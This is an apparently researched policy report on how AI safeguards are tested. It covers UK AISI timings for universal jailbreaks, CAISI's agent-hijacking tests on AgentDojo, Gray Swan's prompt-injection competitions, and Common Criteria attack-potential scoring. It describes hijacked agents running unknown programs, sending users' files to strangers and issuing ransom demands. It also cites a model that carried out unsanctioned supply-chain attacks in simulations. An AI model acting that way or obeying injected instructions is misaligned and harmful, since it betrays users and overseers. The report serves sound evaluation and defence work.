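Developers submit their models voluntarily, and in September 2026 that arrangement nearly broke down. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time it had bypassed the institute. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described British fears that only Washington would review such models in future. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

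The US government had dropped that request by 12 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. He also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

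The access that companies give the institute depends on the test. To measure what a model can do, or what it does without being asked, the institute needs a version with the safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of the model before release, without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. The cyber safeguards were also disabled for AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so neither test measures how well the safeguards work.

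In a safeguard test, the institute's experts attack a model with its safeguards on. The company may supply the forbidden requests that the experts try to get the model to answer, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. This ties the test to what the company says it forbids, but it also lets the company decide how wide a range of requests a "universal" jailbreak has to cover.

### The five-step method

The institute published its method for evaluating safeguards in early 2025, together with a template of questions for developers. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the method in five steps.

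The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. Many company policies are rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. The developer turns such a rule into a requirement for its safeguards, such as preventing users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The institute also sees value in the developer naming the attackers it considered and any assumptions about them, which would supply much of a threat model.

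The second step is to list the safeguards. "System safeguards", such as trained refusals and filters, stop a user from getting harmful answers. "Access safeguards" keep dangerous users out. "Maintenance safeguards", which could include a program that pays people to report jailbreaks, keep the other two effective over time. The method does not cover theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence from people attacking the safeguards, tests on existing datasets or automated attacks. AISI considers it important that third parties produce some of the evidence or assess the developer's own. A developer could still rely heavily on existing datasets, and the re-attack of twelve published defences showed that a good score on old attacks can be very weak evidence of robustness.

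The developer then makes a plan to reassess the safeguards regularly, since people keep finding new jailbreaks. In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute encourages developers to show this justification to outsiders and perhaps publish a redacted version.

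The five-step method covers several elements of a testable requirement, but it doesn't set an attack budget or a pass mark. The developer both writes the requirement and judges whether it has been met. The institute's own results suggest that no current system would meet a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" misuse, so in practice the developer has to decide how much effort an attack should require.

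*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the institute presented in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, follows an imaginary developer through the whole process of making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, members of a red team try to get an AI assistant to answer a set of harmful requests. They may take the requests in any order and type anything they like, and they must have at least the resources that the developer expects a novice misuser to have.

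The result is a curve for each red teamer showing how much effort that person needed to evade the safeguards. In an invented example, one red teamer spends ten hours on the first of 20 requests and then five minutes on each of the others, because the same trick keeps working. Another needs 35 minutes for every request. Both spend between 11 and 12 hours in total, so their totals would not reveal that only the first has found a universal jailbreak, which anyone who learns of it could use at once.

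### From ten minutes to seven hours

The institute's best-known figures come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both systems. This took 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and over seven hours for the second, which required a new jailbreak. The institute estimates that the second took about 40 times as much effort, and expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert.

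The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with about the same accuracy as a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is a demanding standard for success, because some jailbreaks get a model to answer but make the answer much worse.

The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cited the rise from minutes to hours as evidence that "huge strides are being made". Two systems are limited evidence for that claim. AISI doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or two companies' safeguards differed all along. AISI also says the report isn't meant to compare particular models or developers.

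Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. Developers have built extra filters for it, and blocking these requests affects fewer legitimate users than blocking requests about computer security, for example. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, said in a talk that it took five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

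Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even easier to attack, by a factor of 15 according to Davies. Their developers also can't fix copies that people already have.

More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attacks. In data from a public red-teaming competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. This supports testing safeguards separately, since a buyer can't infer their strength from the model's capability.

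Even for biological misuse, the time measured is weak evidence of the harm that a jailbreak could cause. In the 40-fold comparison, AISI measured how often the model complied with forbidden requests. AISI cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did with the results

Newer figures come from tests of OpenAI's models before release. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. The experts developed it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

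OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute tried to test the final safeguards but couldn't, because of a problem with how OpenAI had configured the version it supplied. The updates may well have worked, but the only public measurement of the time needed to break the safeguards was made before them. Under the voluntary arrangement, the institute had no way to delay the release until it could re-test.

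OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, also describes the company's own tests. OpenAI tested jailbreaks using simulated attackers who can change their approach during a conversation, but it tested prompt injection using known attacks. The maker of the CV reader therefore learns little from the card about applicants who invent new prompt injections.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks kept working over long tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and they didn't appear to make the model worse at public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming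 to find similar methods.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card describes a general procedure of reproducing each reported jailbreak, repairing the weakness and testing again. This is useful, but repeating the same attack has the same weakness as any fixed set of tests. A better check would be to give the expert the repaired system and time a new attempt to break it. The repeated rounds before launch came closer to that, and the experts succeeded each time.

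The institute has also tested Anthropic's safeguards. AISI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, among the systems whose tests informed its method. It also credits Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations as they happen, with contributing to the recent progress. Because the 2025 figures are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether the seven-hour result came from a model with these filters.

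### Hours as a measure

Placed side by side, the published times look like a series:

| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024 or 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some jailbreaks |

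The last two rows concern a different kind of misuse, and the requests came from OpenAI, so the table doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving after the second row. If safeguards in the other areas really took only 10 minutes to break in 2025, six hours for cyberattacks could be a considerable improvement, though perhaps only at one company.

Luck also affects the results, since the institute gives only one time per system. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single result of seven hours is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true average between about 2 and 280 hours. Under the same assumption, if the two systems in the first rows had been equally hard to break, the second would have taken at least 40 times as long as the first in only about one comparison in 40. So the rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Assuming a constant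 chance is crude, because experts learn as they go, but the institute would need several independent attackers per system to get a much better estimate.

The time also depends on the tester. Experts who know many jailbreaks start with those that worked on earlier systems, which shortens the test. The 10-minute result is an extreme case because someone else had already found the weakness. It measures the time needed to find and apply that known weakness, which is a fair measure of the danger on that day but a poor measure of how hard the safeguards would be to break without it.

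AI assistance makes expert hours harder to interpret. An expert with a strong model can try many more ideas in an hour than they could a year earlier, so a shorter time may reflect better tools rather than weaker safeguards. Programs can also search, with very little human work, for jailbreaks that get past deployed filters. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip for such a search on GPT-5.6, which would take a single chip about 80 years. A count of expert hours would include very little of that effort.

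Hours of red-teaming can measure different things. The "thousands of hours" in the subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early Anthropic paper on its filters, is the combined time of many people, most of whom may have achieved very little, whereas the institute's figure of seven hours is the time an expert took to succeed. The paper acknowledges that its testers represented only some of the possible attackers and that the prototype refused too many requests to be practical. It also reports that attackers seemed to exploit the way their answers were graded more than the filters themselves, so a tester's hours can also depend on the grading.

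FAR.AI, a research organisation, instead measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its July 2026 test of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The method, set out in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. FAR.AI used the random combinations to estimate the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

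Where it found none, it calculated a lower bound on that cost. For example, if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate is very probably below 0.3%, so an attacker searching in the same way would need more than about 330 attempts on average. Such a bound gives a usable number, unlike a statement that nobody broke the system within a week. But it holds only for that way of searching, and OpenAI had blocked the institute's particular attacks by the time FAR.AI ran its test. FAR.AI's result is therefore consistent with the institute's experts having broken GPT-5.6 in every round before launch.

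*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily users can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. It also recommends that companies report how often safeguards block harmless requests, and that they give results for each major version they offer, because the same model can come with different filters. The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 supports this last recommendation.

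Hours are still a measure worth keeping, because a company's security staff can relate them to their own work. A fall from seven hours to 10 minutes would also be a clear warning if the same team attacked the same system with the same tools. Like an attack success rate, hours need to be reported with the threat model and the rest of the attack budget.

### Findings without a pass mark

The institute doesn't pass or fail a model. This is defensible partly because every system it has tested would have failed the obvious standard of having no universal jailbreak. A graded result can distinguish a system that can be broken with a publicly known trick from one that takes an expert a day's work to break. Companies may also be more willing to share unreleased models when the result can't block a launch, and the institute depends on their cooperation.

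Developers benefit most from these tests because they receive a working attack and can fix the weakness before criminals find it. Buyers benefit much less because they can't use anonymous figures to choose a model, and they can't tell how strong GPT-5.5's final safeguards are, even from the results that name it.

A company that notices the attempts and closes the account may stop an attacker long before the seventh hour. According to GovAI's report, current evaluations largely ignore access controls and monitoring after release, so the institute's times could understate the real difficulty. They could also overstate it, because only the first person to find the jailbreak needs seven hours, and everyone who copies it needs only minutes. Protection against copying depends on how quickly the company learns of the jailbreak and blocks it.

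AISI makes a broader case for imperfect safeguards. Capabilities that only the most advanced models have today will become cheap, and some developers won't protect them. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which anyone can misuse a dangerous capability, which gives governments time to prepare. This is a good reason to value partial resistance, but it doesn't show whether seven hours is enough.

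In Britain, that judgement falls to the developer, which also wants to release the model. If the institute reported a universal jailbreak after release, the finding would have no legal force in Britain, but it would probably oblige a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice to assess its model again.

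## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and tests of AI agents

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute, also relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. Its best-known experiment is about "agent hijacking", or prompt injection against AI agents that carry out tasks such as answering email or making payments.

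### A center without a statute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It was originally the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the government in September 2026 to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The center's official name is therefore now CAISSI, but it published its work on agents as CAISI.

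NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's tasks. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also looks for security weaknesses in models from rival countries, and represents the US in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That last task may make the center reluctant to help the EU define a strict test, even if its researchers know a lot about running one.

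The Commerce Secretary gave the center its role by designation, and no statute sets out its duties. Nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, while the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

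In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements with CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the agreements allow tests before and after release, and that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations.

A month later, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume, in a letter his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI then published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, which rates the Chinese model's safeguards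 and security as "mixed". The pause therefore either ended quickly or didn't cover foreign models.

### The unpublished testing framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the most important tests to agencies other than CAISI. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and cyber defence. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

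Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does.

The order says it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but after those events a company would have good reason to treat a government request as mandatory.

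The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which revealed very little according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders don't even know which models the framework covers, according to Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

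Publication might not help much with adaptive attackers. The framework tests models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. This means it tests how well a model attacks computers, not how well it resists attack.

### The agent-hijacking experiment of January 2025

The center was much more open about an earlier experiment, from when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how its researchers used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues later ran their search attack. AgentDojo simulates four settings (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking) and gives the agent suitable tools in each. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

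The agent ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The researchers spent several days correcting faults in the benchmark and adding more dangerous tasks for the attacker. In these new tasks, the agent frequently obeyed the attacker's instructions to run an unknown program, send all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

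The researchers then worked with colleagues from the UK institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in Workspace and measured success on the rest, so an attack couldn't score well just because it was fitted to tasks its writers had seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had written them for Workspace.

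The 81% is hard to interpret because CAISI doesn't say how many hours or attempts the team needed. The result would be more worrying if the new attacks took an afternoon than if they took several specialists a month.

The researchers also tested the effect of repeating attacks, since a language model can respond differently to the same text each time. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

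About a fifth of the cases withstood all 25 attempts. If every case had carried the same 57% risk on each attempt, all of them would almost certainly have been broken, so the model's resistance varied a lot from case to case. Repeating the same attack shows only how much its success depends on chance. An attacker who rewrote the text after each failure might have broken some of the remaining cases.

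### Averages and severe tasks

The five tasks differed greatly in the harm they could do. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The worst was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The 57% average also combines different success rates. CAISI reports that the rate for stealing data was low, but that the agent often ran the malicious program, which could open the way to many other attacks.

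An average also depends on which tasks the tester includes. Adding five tasks on which attacks always fail would cut the average from 57% to 28.5% without making the agent any safer. If a regulator limited only the average, a provider could pass by including enough tasks on which attacks usually fail. A standard could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each harmful action, with the strictest limits for the worst ones. Recruitment software that can also send email would then have one limit for attacks that raise an unsuitable candidate's rating and another for attacks that leak other candidates' details.

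The experiment's figures are also old, since they come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date. How well newer models have done on AgentDojo has depended almost entirely on the attack. The last two rows of this table come from experiments by Nasr and colleagues on models without any added defence.

| Model | Existing attack | Attack developed against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | 11% | 81% |
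| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 0% | 75% |

The two teams used different attacks and cases, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. It does show why a regulator should be wary of an undated score. More recent models are probably harder to hijack, but they aren't immune. In Google DeepMind's tests of November 2026, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon still succeeded in 34% of cases.

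### Gray Swan's public competitions

A public competition with prizes is one way to keep producing new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025. Contestants could attack an agent over several turns, for instance to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Successful attacks went into benchmarks and public rankings.

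Its next series, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, involved the British and American institutes. In the first round, described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

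This definition lowers the reported attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but it also met the conditions for its answer in only about half of those, so its official rate is 8.5%. Requiring those conditions makes sense for an assistant whose user reads every answer, but much less sense for an agent that works unattended, because the harm is done before anyone looks.

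How successes are counted matters just as much. Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but contestants still found at least one that worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

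Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. The competition also ran ten of the 13 models without extended reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to attack. But "upper bound" is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information could have succeeded more often. Successful attacks also kept coming at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that contestants were running out of them.

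### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 45% of the time on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement may be real, but nobody had had a chance to write attacks for the newer model.

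Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks in the collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The sample of 44 attacks is small, and contestants may have adapted attacks from one model to another during the competition, which would exaggerate the transfer. Still, the difference is large, and it helps explain why Hofer and colleagues had so little success with attacks from a small open model on leading commercial ones.

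This weakens the assumption that applicants can't harm the CV reader if they can't test their tricks on the employer's software. Someone could refine a template on a more resistant model elsewhere, and it might then work on recruitment software that runs on a cheaper one. A template can also work in many settings. One contestant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

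Attacks that worked on the most resistant models therefore make the best fixed test set, but small providers will struggle to get them. Gray Swan gave the full data to the two institutes, and gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open ones. The only attacks it published are 95 against Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model. This protects users from a ready-made collection of dangerous attacks, but it leaves the maker of the CV reader with the least informative ones. However, Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark on request.

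Gray Swan has continued the series with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. A later three-week contest targets agents inside the software that companies use to run them. This setup is closer to the complete systems that the EU AI Act regulates.

### What NIST guidance makes testable

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security evaluations must keep evolving because attackers adapt to particular targets and defences. NIST has not made this a requirement, and its standards and guidelines are voluntary. The best known of these, the AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security but sets no attack budget or pass mark.

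More specific guidance on agents may follow, since in January 2026 CAISI asked for information on securing them. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* cites that request. The institute, a conservative think tank, wants security standards for both the companies that develop the most advanced models and the institutions that use agents, so such standards have some support on the American right.

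NIST's most testable publication is *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its improved version of the benchmark, which is software anyone can download and run. It gives two testers the same tasks and the same definition of success, which are part of what a testable requirement has to state. But a provider that runs it with only the supplied attacks is running a fixed test, and could report a misleadingly good result like the 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

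The experiment's procedure could be more useful to a standards body. The body could require testers to develop new attacks on some of the tasks, measure them on the rest, repeat each attack and report every harmful action separately. Two competent testers could follow those instructions, but their results would be comparable only if the standard also specified how much effort to put into developing the attacks.

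## Attack potential in security certification

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, provide a way to measure the effort behind an attack. A laboratory scores each successful attack on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The total is the attack potential, and a product fails if any successful attack scores too low for the level of resistance the developer claims.

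### How a laboratory scores an attack

The standard has two parts, the criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) and a method for applying them (ISO/IEC 18045). The developer first writes a "security target", which describes what the product protects and against which threats. According to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the laboratory then looks for weaknesses, works out which ones an attacker of a given strength could exploit, and tries the attacks. This analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest, the evaluator only searches public sources for known weaknesses. At the top two, the evaluator also examines all the design documents according to a plan.

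The methodology includes a worked example in which a computer terminal open to anyone asks for a PIN of four to six digits. In the worst case, the user picks only four. No digit may repeat, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible PINs, or 5,026 without simple sequences such as 4567. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make one guess a minute indefinitely. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

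| Factor | Possible points | Guessing the PIN |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (a month or more of access) | 1 (easy access) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several specially made tools) | 0 |

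The total is 2. The methodology itself gives it as 1, and since "easy" access means less than a day, a strict evaluator could award 4 points for access and arrive at 5. The result is the same in each case, because an attack that scores below 10 fails the product at every level:

| Score of the easiest working attack | Highest level the product can pass | Label in the EU scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None | None |
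| 10–13 | AVA_VAN.2 | Substantial |
| 14–19 | AVA_VAN.3 | High |
| 20–24 | AVA_VAN.4 | High |
| 25 or more | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

If the terminal allowed only one guess an hour, the same attack would take about 15 weeks. It would then score 13 points for time and 10 for access, and the product could pass AVA_VAN.4.

Attacks that score above the claimed level don't count against the product. The laboratory records them as "residual vulnerabilities", so a certified product may have known weaknesses. Claiming resistance up to a stated level is more honest than calling the product "resilient", and more useful because a buyer can compare the level with the attackers they expect.

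The score measures what an attack requires, whereas an attack budget limits the resources the tester may use. A laboratory that searches badly will find no easy attack and pass the product, so even with scoring, a failed attack proves little. Common Criteria also state that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

### The smart-card version

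The smart-card industry has made the most thorough adjustment. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds two scores for each attack: the effort of finding it and demonstrating it once ("identification"), and the effort of repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions ("exploitation"). The evaluator assumes that the first attacker shares everything, although ENISA notes that rival criminals may not.

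If the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores no points. A universal jailbreak is the closest equivalent in AI.

ENISA also comes close to setting an attack budget. Testing a new chip at the highest level should take about three person-months, and a laboratory that deviates from this has to give reasons. Evaluators may extrapolate from partial results, so they can rate an attack at more than four months without spending four months on it. The developer can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the developer and evaluators can't agree.

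Scores also fall as attacks become familiar. The effort of inventing a new type of attack counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets and the scheme then harmonises. After that date, the same attack on the same kind of card scores lower.

*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) argues that evaluators apply the smart-card method beyond its intended use because few other methods are established. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry association. He points out that the method concentrates on physical attacks, while connected devices mainly face remote ones, and that it hardly considers attacks that combine several weaknesses. He also lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long an attack takes. If agents do in a day what took an expert a month, many existing scores will overstate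 how difficult the attacks are.

### Certificates under the EU scheme

The EU's version of the Common Criteria, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), developers can't assess their own products. A certificate is "substantial" at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" at AVA_VAN.3 to 5.

The "high" label includes products certified at AVA_VAN.3, which have to resist only attackers of "Enhanced-Basic" strength, two grades below the top. AI software will rarely get a higher level, because the top two are normally open only to smart cards, hardware in secure boxes and a few other listed products. The official mark must show the AVA_VAN level as well as the label, so a careful buyer can see which level the product reached.

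Certificates last up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. A five-year certificate that expired today would be older than ChatGPT. But the developer also has continuing duties, and a newly discovered weakness sets off a fixed procedure:

1. The developer records the weakness and analyses its impact, where applicable by calculating the attack potential.
2. If the weakness probably affects the certificate, the developer reports it without undue delay.
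3. If an attacker within the certified level could exploit it and a remedy exists, the developer proposes the remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
4. If no remedy exists, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

The last step would be severe for AI. Researchers don't have a reliable remedy for prompt injection, so a language-model product could permanently lose its certificate because of a single low-effort attack.

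Attackers can also become more capable without anyone finding a particular weakness in the product. A laboratory can then re-assess the unchanged product, concentrating on the tests that the new threats affect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified that if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The rules set no date for a re-assessment, so somebody has to notice that the threats have changed and ask for one.

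Changes to the product are easier to detect, at least in theory. The products sold must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. Since December 2025 the rules have defined a major change, which requires a new evaluation, as one that may reduce the assurance in the certificate. Several minor changes can together count as major. For a CV reader, cutting the model's reasoning time would probably count as a major change, and an unannounced update by the model's supplier might too.

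The EUCC also has a rule for products built on other certified products. If a possible weakness affects both, the maker of the underlying product must inform the holders of the certificates that depend on it. A model supplier would therefore have to warn the maker of the CV reader, but only if both the model and the reader were certified.

### How a certificate counts under the AI Act

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, an AI system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the certificate covers them, if the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal.

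What a certificate covers depends on the security target, which the developer may write itself. The maker of a CV reader could have its login and its storage of applicants' data certified and leave out the model. The certificate would be genuine, but it shouldn't create any presumption that the model resists hidden instructions. ENISA publishes each certificate and, under the 2025 amendment, its security target, so an employer or an authority could check what the laboratory tested. Employers have no comparable record for recruitment software that goes through internal control alone.

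If a product stops meeting the EUCC's rules and this might affect its compliance with another law that relies on the certificate, the cybersecurity authority must immediately tell the authority that enforces that law.

### A scoring table for image recognition

The general table has no entries specific to AI. ISO/IEC 25959, a project that began in 2025, would adapt it to image recognition based on deep learning, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance. The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, gives two reasons for adapting the table: it contains nothing about attacks on deep learning, and its four grades of attacker don't match the three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high).

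Laboratories have to search public sources for possible attacks, and the volume of research makes this difficult. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title and a further 613 with "poisoning attacks", compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness. A laboratory can't read all of these in an evaluation meant to last a few months, so it would use the new table to discard attacks that require more effort than the product has to resist.

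This problem may be smaller at the lowest levels than the proposal suggests. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 aren't expected to know particular conference papers, though they may have to search public material to keep up to date. But researchers publish many of the best attacks on AI at conferences, so evaluators who don't know those papers could miss them.

The new table would keep the five factors but express them in terms that AI researchers use. These include the number of queries to the model, the computing time on graphics processors, how easily a person would notice the attack, and whether it is "black-box" or "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows little about the model or everything. The proposal gives an example for each of three levels of risk:

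- Low risk, such as image recognition for uncritical personal use. The laboratory concentrates on black-box attacks and ignores those for which the attacker has to train a model.
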